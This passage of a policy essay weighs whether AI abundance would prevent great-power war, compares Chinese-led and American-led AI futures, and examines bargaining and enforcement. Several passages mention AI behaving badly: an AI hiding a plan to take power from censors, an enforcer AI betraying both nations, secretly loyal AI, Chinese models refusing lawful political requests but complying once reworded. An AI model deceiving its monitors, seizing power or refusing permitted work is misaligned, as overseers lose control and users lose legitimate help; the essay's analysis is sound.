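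| How the state values resources | Greatest risk worth taking if resources grow by half | If they grow a thousandfold | If the loser still gets 10% of the enlarged total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71% | 44% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | 59% | 8% | 27% |
| Score of 1.4 | 54% | 1% | 19% |

The figures in the last column do not depend on growth. With logarithmic utility, the condition is (1 − p) × ln(1.8G) + p × ln(0.2G) = ln(G). The ln(G) terms cancel, leaving p = ln(1.8) / ln(9), or about 27 percent. Abundance therefore makes a government more cautious only if conflict would destroy that abundance.

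A nuclear war might well do that, and so might a rushed project that lost control of its AI. But a country that expected to disarm its rival quickly, with little damage to either side, would not have this reason for restraint. Abundance also adds little restraint if the war would be terrible anyway. If conflict left both states with a tenth of what they have now, the greatest acceptable risk would be only 18 percent if resources grew by half and 6 percent if they grew a thousandfold.

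Drexler also argues that nobody could be confident enough of winning. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he lists what a government would have to predict: how fast AI will advance, what new weapons its rivals will develop, and how a war would go with AI on both sides. These are good reasons to doubt victory, but governments have often started wars they were wrongly sure of winning.

### What the logarithm leaves out

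Under logarithmic utility, a bigger share stays just as valuable as the total grows. Raising a state's share from 50 to 90 percent adds ln(1.8), or about 0.59, to its utility at any scale. Growth increases only what the state gains from having 50 percent, which gives it more to lose.

Drexler says in a footnote that most people would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, though a logarithmic measure of value treats the two gains as equal. How much people value a gain therefore depends on how wealthy they are when they choose. He takes this to support his argument, since a government choosing today, while it is poor by comparison, would see little difference between two enormous fortunes.

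By the same reasoning, the government has to see the whole expansion in advance and treat it as one decision. Drexler says a series of small decisions would be different. Ten doublings multiply resources by 1,024, but a government that looks only one doubling ahead chooses with G equal to 2. It should then accept a risk of up to 46 percent, and if that doubling ends in an equal split, it faces the same choice at the next one. Leaders who don't believe in thousandfold growth will behave as if resources were about to grow by the usual few percent.

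Drexler knows that most people don't believe in this kind of abundance. In his 2018 talk he complained that officials find none of the physically realistic technologies credible. He wants analysts to prepare plans now for sharing the gains, so that governments can use them when events discredit the old assumptions.

### Wars that were not about wealth

In 1910 the British writer Norman Angell argued in a best-selling book that conquest no longer made industrial countries richer. His economic argument was largely correct, but the First World War still began four years later.

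In *Why Nations Fight*, the international relations scholar Richard Ned Lebow studied the motives for 94 wars since 1648 that involved rising or great powers. He found that the desire for standing among other states was a primary or secondary motive in 62 of them, and that revenge played a part in another 11. The search for security was responsible for only 19, according to a review for the Carnegie Council. Lebow assigned the motives using his own rules, and historians still argue about individual wars, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

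His finding about change over time partly supports Drexler. Wars for material gain declined sharply once governments stopped believing that one country could grow rich only by impoverishing another, but wars for security did not decline in the same way. If better ideas about wealth have already removed much of the material motive for war, there is less of that motive left for abundance to remove.

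### Status

There can be only one richest country, however rich they all become. Drexler answers that everyone could keep their place in the ranking while living far better. In his example, billionaires would build starships and the world's poor would have orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who mainly want to avoid falling in rank, but it does not help if the United States wants to stay first and China wants to replace it.

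In the example above, a state that cared only about its rank would instead have nothing to lose by trying for 90 percent, however likely the attempt was to fail. Conflict would return both sides to equal holdings, leaving them with the same rank as a fair split would.

Countries can compete for status without fighting, as the Americans and Soviets did by racing to the Moon. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow expects wars among great powers to become much rarer because changed ideas mean that war no longer brings them standing. Countries can also care about different rankings, with one taking pride in its space stations and another in its films. Drexler jokes that each side could enjoy having stopped its rival from dominating the world while achieving the peace it had publicly promised.

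Nations compete with each other for standing, which could keep America and China rivals even after both had more wealth than they could use. Individuals compete for status too, but usually with people near them. A billionaire in Shenzhen, for example, may care more about being richer than the neighbors than about competing with America.

### Places that nobody can copy

In his talk, Drexler said that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd once everyone expected great abundance. This is plausible for the sea's fish and gas, which AI-run industry could replace, but less so for the islands, which governments also value as military positions and symbols of national pride.

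AI could make disputed land more valuable compared with many other things. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that computing power and robots may become cheaper relative to resources in more limited supply. *AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise predicts that land, energy and human time will stay limited while knowledge becomes abundant. Some land has substitutes, since a country short of farmland could grow food indoors, but people who believe God chose Jerusalem would not see any other place as a substitute.

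Taiwan is valuable partly for its chip factories, and AI might help other countries build their own. But Beijing claimed the island decades before Taiwan made advanced chips. The Communist Party regards unification as a national aim, and a China a thousand times richer could want it just as much. The conflict over Jerusalem is between two national movements, but it also extends beyond them, because Jews, Muslims and Christians all over the world care who controls the city.

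Abundance could even make territorial bargains harder. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 partly because it needed money. A government that had all the money it could use would have less reason to sell territory.

Drexler admits the gap in another essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, where he gives two rival powers illustrative payoffs. If they cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. With those numbers, trying to dominate a cooperative rival is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 97.5 percent. But he notes that the small difference between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc." If reclaiming territory were worth another 20 to the winner, an 89 percent chance would be enough.

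### Power over people

Drexler also concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". AI can produce millions of obedient robots, but someone who wants people to obey them may not accept robots as a substitute, and the number of people will not grow a thousandfold.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018) that most people's desire for power is soon satisfied, and that most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. This is probably true of most people, but heads of government are unusual, and many have spent their careers taking risks to gain power over others.

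A ruler of that kind would not have to leave anyone poor. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that it could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its output. They say the most important thing is that it gives something. A conqueror could easily afford this and still refuse his new subjects any say in how they lived. Defeat would then be much less frightening for people who mainly wanted comfort, but hardly less so for those who wanted freedom.

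The desire to rule can be national, since citizens sometimes enjoy seeing their country command others. But a ruler can also satisfy it at home. An American president who wanted unlimited power would threaten Americans before he threatened anyone in China, so in every country this desire brings rulers into conflict with their own citizens.

### Values that never have enough

On some moral views, which *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calls linear, twice the resources can do twice as much good. Someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, for example, will always have a use for another planet. On linear views, people would have to use almost all available resources in one very specific way for the future to be even half as good as it could be, so getting only a fair share of those resources would be a serious loss.

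Selfish aims can work the same way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives examples of people who want to own galaxies as collector's items, build ever more shrines to themselves, or have more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival.

Growing wealth would make such aims more important, because people would satisfy their ordinary needs first and spend the rest on whatever they never tired of. Suppose, as another illustration, that a state has logarithmic utility for its citizens' comfort and also a cause with linear utility, which it values so little that it spends nothing on it until it is 200 times as rich as today. Beyond that point, it spends everything extra on the cause. In units of logarithmic utility, holdings of m times today's level are then worth ln(200) + (m − 200)/200. If the choice between a fair split and a grab is otherwise the same as before, the greatest risk worth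 taking is:

- 59 percent if resources grow by half
- 11 percent if they grow a hundredfold
- 30 percent if they grow a thousandfold
- 42 percent if they grow ten-thousandfold.

In this example, abundance first calms the state and then makes it reckless again. The turning point depends on how much the state cares about the cause, and a state without such a cause would never reach one.

Forethought doubts the hopeful version of this argument, in which people who have bought everything they want for themselves spend the rest on helping others. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but they give away about $50 billion. Advanced technology would also give people many new ways to spend money on themselves.

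People with different values can still make very good bargains. If most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, they could have the Milky Way while those who want as many happy lives as possible take the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. Bargaining works worst between people who want the same resources for similar but incompatible purposes. For example, two groups who each want the universe to worship their own god would find it harder to bargain with each other than with an environmentalist.

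Abundance can also create new disputes. Some environmentalists might want most of the universe left as a nature reserve, and they would see settling other stars as a disaster, however fairly governments divided the stars.

These disagreements would mostly cut across nations. Some people in both Boston and Beijing would fill the galaxies with happy lives, and others in both cities would leave the galaxies alone. One of these views would become a national aim if a government adopted it as its official ideology and had the power to act on it.

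### Fear of attack

A state whose share fell from half to 10 percent of a thousandfold larger total would be 200 times as rich as today, but its rival would have nine times as much as it did. That gap matters because a state's safety, unlike its comfort, depends partly on what its rival has. An economy that is a thousand times as productive can also make a thousand times as many drones. Two governments that wanted nothing from each other might still arm, because neither could be sure of the other's intentions. This fear remains a national motive for as long as states control the armies, though a company with its own army would cause the same fear.

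Drexler accepts the point, writing in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." He replies that a rival's wealth is dangerous only if the rival can use it to attack, and that AI could prevent such an attack. AI-run factories could build so many defensive systems so quickly that an attack would be pointless. Defensive weapons would not have to be cheaper than offensive ones if there were far more of them. Each side would also let the other check that it was not preparing to attack, using arrangements that revealed certain facts and kept others secret.

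The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states have most to fear when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler draws on this argument and thinks AI could change both conditions.

But strong defenses can help an attacker. A country with good missile defenses could strike first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left, which is one reason the Americans and Soviets agreed to limit such defenses in 1972. Drexler's plan therefore needs both sides to build their defenses at about the same time and to limit their offensive forces. Otherwise the richer state could build more weapons than the poorer state's defenses could stop.

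The plan also requires extensive surveillance. For example, Drexler suggests that AI could prevent engineered pandemics by monitoring the manufacture of genetic material worldwide, and he acknowledges that intervention on this scale could be dystopian.

A plan for rivals to build defenses good enough to stop each other would be easiest to carry out between states with similar AI. A country far ahead would have to give up its chance to dominate by letting its rival build those defenses. Drexler argues that abundance gives it a reason to do so, because it could become enormously rich without dominating anyone. A leader who wanted status, control of Taiwan, or the whole universe for his cause might still refuse.

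## Whether a Chinese-led future would differ from an American-led one

One country might get far ahead and keep control of its AI. American politicians take for granted that everyone would be better off if that country were the United States. Oscar Delaney, who estimated the odds that Chinese sabotage could restrain America, wondered whether he favored an American lead only because of his own circumstances. He is not American. He examined the question in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.

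### Delaney's comparison

Delaney expects most people in a future run by the Party to live fairly well. A superintelligence could plan an economy well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people around 1960. Like Alexander, he thinks the Party might become less repressive if its power were secure, since it could use tiny drones to stop anyone who became violent and let peaceful critics speak. He is far from confident, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when secure.

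His main worry is that moral progress would stop. Over the past few centuries people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he thinks most of these changes began in the West. The best future may depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet. A society that tolerates strange opinions is more likely to find such ideas than one whose official doctrine is Xi Jinping Thought. If people settle much of the universe, the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be enormous. He blames the Party rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares that culture and is far more liberal.

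Delaney gives little weight to the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans when he judges the distant future, because he expects nearly everyone in a Chinese-led future, biological or digital, to be culturally Han Chinese. This is a poor reason to discount the persecution, since how a government treats one weak group is evidence of how it would treat others, which might include trillions of digital minds.

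Delaney thinks a Chinese lead would significantly worsen the risk of losing control of AI. Most research on the danger has come from the West, so he expects a leading Chinese project to put less effort into preventing it. He also expects any Chinese lead to be narrow, because America is ahead now, and a narrow lead would leave both countries racing recklessly. A large American lead would at least give America time for safety work, if it chose to do it. But this second argument is about the size of the lead, and a China that was two years ahead would have just as much time for safety work.

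He finds no clear answer on whether a large lead would make war more or less likely. A country that was far behind might see that it could not win, or it might become desperate. Overall, he concludes that an American lead is better and that denying China computing power is sensible. He would also like more people in China to work on AI safety and on new moral ideas, in case China does lead.

One reader was torn but slightly preferred a Chinese-led future, despite a family history with the Party. The reader feared that Western subcultures would break away with their own AI and found space colonies under their own rules. The reader also pointed out that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. Freedom to try new moral ideas does include freedom to try terrible ones, but in the survey about creating hell, respondents in China were more likely than Americans to want it created.

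### Rights, elections and records

Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked LessWrong users in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025) whether anyone had ever justified the usual assumption that AGI under the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than AGI under the US government. Tomás B. wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system.

In the most popular answer, Erich Grunewald argued that China's government censors the press and controls far more of society than America's does, so the world would be less likely to hear about an accident or a reckless decision in a Chinese AI project. America has courts, journalists, voters and private organizations that might stop somebody from using early AGI to seize power. Another commenter objected that the leading laboratories in both countries publish little. That is largely true of their research,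 but an American employee who leaks a document can usually find a newspaper willing to print it.

Jackson Wagner emphasized elections. If AI put millions of Americans out of work, they could vote for a government with quite different economic ideas, and they would get several chances to do so before anything became permanent. China changed course just as sharply when Deng Xiaoping replaced Mao's policies with market reforms, but only after Mao died.

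The Chinese government's record on personal freedom is much worse than the American government's. It jails critics, and for decades it enforced limits on births, sometimes with forced abortions and sterilizations. Wagner thinks the police state in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, exceeds anything the United States has done to its own citizens. That may be true of recent decades, but it is hard to defend over a longer period, because the United States enslaved millions of people until 1865. The United States also imprisons about five times as large a share of its population as China does, according to official figures, which exclude the Xinjiang camps.

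The best argument for a Chinese-led future is what China has done for its poor. In the late 1970s it was poorer per person than sub-Saharan Africa, and it has since eliminated malaria and nearly eliminated child malnutrition. One commenter on Tomás B.'s post therefore expected the Party to share the wealth from AGI more fairly than America, where billionaires have so much influence. Wagner replied that Xi has campaigned against inequality but also against "welfarism", by which Xi means handouts that make people lazy. In recessions, Xi has preferred funding industry to giving households money to spend. Neither government has yet had to decide what to do with wealth produced with almost no human labor.

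Nobody in the debate showed that Chinese people care less about freedom. A commenter cited a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who used surveys from 87 countries. The gap between Asia and the West in support for personal freedom and democracy disappeared once he accounted for education and access to information. Like the example of Taiwan, this suggests that the difference lies in who governs and could change.

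The US government could change too. Several commenters said that people who trust it with AGI are picturing the government of the past 50 years. Thane Ruthenis argued that earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of habit, even with overwhelming power, but that Donald Trump's is eager to test every limit. Trump tried to stay in office after losing the 2020 election, and failed because state officials, judges and his own vice president refused to help. American democracy was strong enough to remove a president who did not want to leave, but in 2024 nearly half of those who voted chose him, and he returned to office.

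### The view from other countries

Brazilians and Kenyans cannot vote in the United States or China, so American elections protect them only if American voters care what happens to them. Some might hope to become citizens. About 15 percent of people in the United States were born abroad, compared with 0.1 percent in China, and China's 2010 census counted fewer than 1,500 naturalized citizens. A commenter on Tomás B.'s post added that nearly every nation has descendants in America who feel some loyalty to the old country. These are advantages of an American-led future, but a government with superintelligence would not need immigrants and could stop admitting them.

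China looks better than the United States on how often it has used force far from home. It has one acknowledged military base abroad, in Djibouti, while the United States has hundreds. Since 1949 China has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, all on or near its borders. Its last large war was in 1979, and the United States has since fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, among other places.

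China's restraint may be partly due to weakness, since for most of that time it had no navy that could fight across an ocean. A European in 1895 could have called the United States a peaceful country that kept to its own continent, but three years later it took the Philippines from Spain. A country's conduct when it is weak is poor evidence of what it would do with superintelligence. America's conduct is somewhat better evidence, because the United States has been the strongest country for decades. It has overthrown foreign governments, but it did not use its four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons to conquer anyone.

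The two governments also differ in what they want from foreigners. A commenter called Ben imagined a Chinese AI that considered Confucian ideas best for China and left other nations to their inferior ways as long as they did not harm Chinese interests. He suggested an American AI might believe democracy was right for everyone and the Taliban were a problem to solve even if they never troubled America again. Ben found American ideals more attractive, but thought the belief that they were right for everyone made it more likely that one power would rule the world.

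The same belief has made America more generous. Its AIDS program, begun in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives, most of them in Africa. But in 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the agency that delivered much of American aid. Trump has also said he wants to take over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally. And an American lead does not always favor democracies. OpenAI agreed to build data centers in the United Arab Emirates, where political parties are illegal, and described the agreement as "rooted in democratic values".

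People in other countries have different reasons to prefer one side. Someone in Taiwan, which Beijing intends to absorb, has an obvious reason to want an American lead, while a Cuban who has lived their whole life under an American embargo may not. For people in countries that have no dispute with either power, America's record of aid and immigration gives it an edge, but that edge depends heavily on who is president.

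### Which government would stop a dangerous AI

Some people who dislike the Party still think it might be the safer leader, because it would not tolerate any rival, including a machine. This argument rests mainly on an observation by Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the Party fears somebody will use AI to take its power, so it wants a way to stop everything. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of cybersecurity, had said that China should not go all out on AI before it knew what the brakes were. Shih expects the Party to put people in government agencies and companies who can halt an AI. He is all but certain that DeepSeek already has someone at its headquarters who can shut it down, since every major Chinese internet company does.

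Beijing has also accepted slower progress for other aims. It has publicized court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI, which makes AI less profitable. After Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips, Beijing turned them down to help its own chip makers. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, less than a twentieth of the American total, and China remains far behind even with the highest estimates of state funding included.

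American companies, by contrast, ignored a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. When the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown that September, Trump answered that he wanted to stay ahead.

This evidence shows that Beijing has priorities other than speed, but not that stopping a dangerous AI is one of them. A government that expected a long race would also refuse its rival's chips, so that it could learn to make its own. Low private investment may only mean that investors expect lower profits. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Xi met its founder and China's big technology companies rushed to adopt its model.

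The Party's safeguards may also target the wrong danger. When Patel asked what would make officials shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of one that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. An AI secretly planning to take power would avoid the subject and praise the Party, so officials watching for banned material might not notice it.

Someone must also report the danger, and officials in authoritarian systems have strong reasons not to. Before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Soviet officials knew that type of reactor had a flaw but did not tell its operators. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. A worried engineer at a Chinese AI company could complain to superiors, but they may have promised their own superiors success, and the engineer would probably be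 punished for telling the public. A leak in the United States might do more good, as a leaked memo does in the better ending of *AI 2027*.

America also has more people looking for the danger. In the discussion of Tomás B.'s post, Wagner asked where China's equivalents of METR and the AI Security Institute were, and which Chinese AI researchers had resigned in protest over safety. Mitchell Porter replied with a 2024 report in which the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and identified 11 important research groups. China's effort was smaller than America's but growing.

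Even a clear difference in safety might not justify a race. One commenter imagined that AI would end in catastrophe 15 percent of the time under American leadership and 22 percent under Chinese leadership. Suppose that America has an 80 percent chance of leading. The overall risk is then 16.4 percent, and raising America's chance to 90 percent would lower it to 15.7. But if the effort also raised the risk under both countries' leadership by one percentage point, the overall risk would be 16.7 percent, higher than if America had not made the effort. Grunewald made the related point that policies more often affect whether China gets AGI three months or twelve months after America than which country gets it.

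### National values in today's AI

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Bill Drexel (2026) describes three ways the rivalry could determine what values AI spreads. In *breakaway dominance*, one country gets so far ahead that its values spread with its power, as British law and language did during the industrial revolution. In *encoded values*, AI spreads the principles its makers build into products that other people use. In *emergent control regimes*, the rivals gradually agree on rules, as the Americans and Soviets did for nuclear weapons.

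Drexel, who works at the Hudson Institute, thinks American officials pay far too much attention to breakaway dominance. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned its part into a tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. Drexel concludes that a technology does not keep its inventors' values unless somebody works to preserve them. China does this by requiring AI to "uphold core socialist values". He says the United States has no comparable plan and its AI may weaken democracy through deepfakes and political manipulation. He wants a presidential council or a commission of Congress to work out what democratic AI should be.

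In China, companies must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before the public can use it, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to the research institute CEIAS. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the American ones less than 3 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the rules took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu warn that their comparison cannot prove it.

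A later experiment compares each model with itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. They put them in English to four Chinese and four American models:

| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models refuse | American models refuse |
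|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | Under 1% |

The Chinese model Kimi explained how to organize a petition in a Canadian city but would not do so for a Chinese one. Chinese models were also more likely to refuse users who wanted to organize people than users who only wanted to express an opinion. Even when the user supported the government, they refused 54 percent of requests to mobilize its supporters and 24 percent of requests to praise it without organizing anyone. Chinese social media censors have long made a similar distinction, because any crowd that can organize itself might one day turn against the Party.

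The American figures, though smaller, are still surprising, because no American law requires these companies to protect Beijing. Training data may partly explain them. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that governments that control their media influence AI everywhere, because developers train models on what those media publish. The researchers explain in *Good Authority* that ChatGPT and Claude described China's leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English. American models also have sensitive subjects of their own. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the topics GPT-4.1 refused most were Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

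These studies show that a government can make companies restrict what their AI does, and that the restrictions affect foreigners who use it. They show much less about what the AI would do if it had power. When a piece of criticism did not involve organizing anyone, three of the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested could recognize this 95 percent of the time, yet Chinese models often refused to help with such criticism. In a separate test on other political requests, the Chinese models complied with about three quarters of the requests they had first refused once these were automatically reworded. The models had learned to refuse certain requests but hardly seemed devoted to the Party. A superintelligence might have deeper values than these models seem to, or it might merely obey its owner, and we cannot tell which from today's refusals.

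### Before and after superintelligence

If the Chinese Communist Party no longer feared revolt, it might stop censoring people, as Delaney half expects, or it might enforce the same rules perfectly. Present censorship is therefore better evidence of what Chinese leaders fear than of how they would rule without that fear. American freedoms are also uncertain evidence of how the United States would be governed, since a president with an obedient superintelligence could ignore the people who now protect those freedoms.

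The difference also depends on when advanced AI arrives. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as the *AI 2027* group now expects, he may be president when somebody decides whom the first superintelligence obeys. Anyone who hopes Americans will have elected somebody better by then is counting on slower progress. In China, Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has no obvious successor, so a delay of a few years would be less likely to change who was in charge.

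America has its clearest advantage during the months when people are still making that decision. If an American engineer found that a president or chief executive had ordered an AI to be secretly loyal to that leader, the engineer could tell a reporter, a senator or a judge, and one of them might act while the army still consisted of people. A Chinese engineer who found that Xi had given such an order could safely tell almost nobody.

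## Whether rivals could agree to share the outcome

Neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure it will lead when AI becomes most powerful, and each fears what the other would do with a large lead. Both might therefore prefer to agree in advance on how to divide the power and resources that AI brings. But each would have to believe that the other would honor the agreement even after pulling far ahead.

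### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War damages both sides, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states so often fail to reach one. In his example, two states have $100 to divide. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the $100. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

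States fail to reach such bargains partly because they keep secrets and bluff. If both are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by talking frankly, but a state gets better terms by exaggerating its strength, so its rival has reason not to believe it. A state may also hide its real strength because revealing it would help its rival. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians thought. Fearon argues that explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

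Some prizes also seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which only one prince can hold. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because governments can pay each other or trade one issue for another. Mafia bosses have even used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the problem in such disputes is whether the two sides will keep their promises. For example, two states could draw lots for a holy city instead of fighting over it, but the loser would have to honor the result.

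### A promise that a rising power cannot make

Promises are hardest to believe when power is shifting. To illustrate Fearon's argument, suppose two states divide $100 every year for ten years. They are equally strong this year, but from next year one will have much better AI, and the other's chance of winning a war will fall to 10 percent. A war still costs each side $20, and the winner takes everything from then on.

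1. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × $1,000 − $20 = $480.
2. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most $100 this year.
3. From next year, war would be worth only 0.1 × $900 − $20 = $70 to the declining state, so the rising state can keep the peace by giving it that much over the remaining nine years.
4. Waiting is therefore worth $170, and the declining state attacks.

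Both states would have been better off taking $50 a year each. The rising state might sincerely promise this, but next year it could demand more, and no court could stop it. The declining state may therefore go to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. This can happen without either state being greedy or misjudging the other. Fearon thinks Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing army in this way.

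Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan is for America to get far ahead and then offer China a deal, but by then nobody could hold America to its promises. One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals gain territory to match their own conquests. In the example, if the rising state shared enough AI to keep the declining state's chance of winning at 45 percent, waiting would be worth $100 + 0.45 × $900 − $20 = $485 to the declining state, and it would keep the peace. By this reasoning, selling advanced chips to China might make war less likely, though it would also shrink America's lead.

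Surprise attacks create a similar problem. Suppose that in the original $100 example whoever strikes first wins 75 percent of the time. Striking first is then worth $55 to either state, and no split gives both of them $55. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Neither can rely on the threat of later punishment, because he may be dead by then. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself, and says that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, however, argues that secrets, and even more so unreliable promises, create a significant risk of preemptive war over AI.

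### What AI would change

AI could make governments better at predicting who would win a war. Fearon suggests that honest mistakes about complicated facts may cause more disagreement about relative strength than secrets do, and two governments with good AI advisers should make fewer such mistakes. But AI will also give governments more secrets. A government that had found a flaw in its rival's missile network could not mention it in negotiations, because the rival would fix it.

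AI could also help each side check what the other is doing. An AI inspector might search a data center, report only whether anyone was training a forbidden model there, and delete everything else it had seen. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and it could not search a data center it didn't know about.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes several ways to make promises more reliable. In one, two powers would grow in step, each retaliating against small violations before they became large. As with deterrence by sabotage, each would need to remain able to hurt the other. This approach fails if one side can secretly build something decisive.

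A government could also put AI in charge of retaliation, so that its rival would expect a response even when the leaders might back down. Unlike the Soviet Dead Hand nuclear system, such an AI could answer a small violation with a small punishment. A government could even install AI that would damage its own country if its leaders broke the agreement. But its rival would have to confirm that the AI would do this, which might be as hard as detecting a violation.

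A more ambitious plan is for America and China to build an AI-controlled army together to enforce the agreement on both. No such force has ever policed the great powers, partly because whoever captured it would rule everyone. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof. But in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the two countries trust such an AI and it betrays them both.

Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these methods would work, but thinks leaders may find them too strange to rely on. Governments would also want years to test an AI enforcer, and they may not have that long, because AI able to defeat the enforcer may arrive at about the same time as the enforcer itself.

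### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Forethought argues that rivals should agree to share future resources before either knows who will win, because the winner would have little reason to share afterward. In its example, America and China each have 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1, and both think the odds are even. If each government values every doubling of its resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. Both would therefore prefer an equal split, which would give each 5,000.

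The gain shrinks as one country pulls ahead. If its chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 10,000^p units to it, and it will reject any smaller share:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |
| Certain | 10,000 | 1 |

An equal split suits both countries until the leader's chance of winning passes about 92 percent. Above that, the leader wants more than half, and once it is certain of winning, it has no selfish reason to share. America is ahead now, but a president who put its chance at 80 percent should still welcome an equal split.

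A government that valued every unit equally, however, would gain nothing by sharing. Sharing also requires the two governments to roughly agree on each side's odds of winning. If each thinks it has a 95 percent chance, each will want at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no split can satisfy both.

Even a deal that both governments want may not survive. They sign it because neither knows who will win, but by the time they have to share, the winner knows it has won and may no longer want to. Forethought notes that a deal can be worth making even if it might collapse. This is true if a collapse leaves both countries where they would have been without the deal. But a country that had slowed its own AI work because it trusted the deal would be worse off than if it had never signed.

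### Reasons not to settle too soon

Leaders who made such a deal might not understand what they were giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. A government that thinks of space as empty could make the same mistake with its share of the solar system. People might also change their minds about what resources are for once AI has helped them think about it.

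A deal between two powers can also ignore everyone else. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the newly discovered lands outside Europe between themselves without asking the people who lived there. England and France later ignored the agreement. If America and China divided the solar system today, more than six billion people in other countries would have as much reason to object.

A time limit would limit the harm from mistakes in an agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. A treaty on space could similarly cover only the resources that countries might use within 20 years. But whichever country was stronger after 20 years would get better terms in the next treaty, so both might start racing again as the date approached. Forethought also considers clauses that would let a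 later AI cancel a deal if the parties had reasoned badly. But if the winner could influence that AI, it could use such a clause to escape the deal.

Forethought finds deals between major powers the most promising of the early deals it considers, and the hardest to achieve. It prefers two political systems to one, because people could compare them and the two sides could bargain over their different values. People living under the worse system would benefit much less if their government did not let them leave.

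### A coalition that might become a world government

Countries could also share power by building AGI together. Forethought's note *AGI and World Government* argues that this would matter a great deal if the first AGI project became a world government without anyone planning it. The board that controlled the project's first AGI would by default control every later AI the project built. If an intelligence explosion soon produced superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, stop them from building superintelligence, and claim the resources of space. The project could then choose whether to hand power back to other governments.

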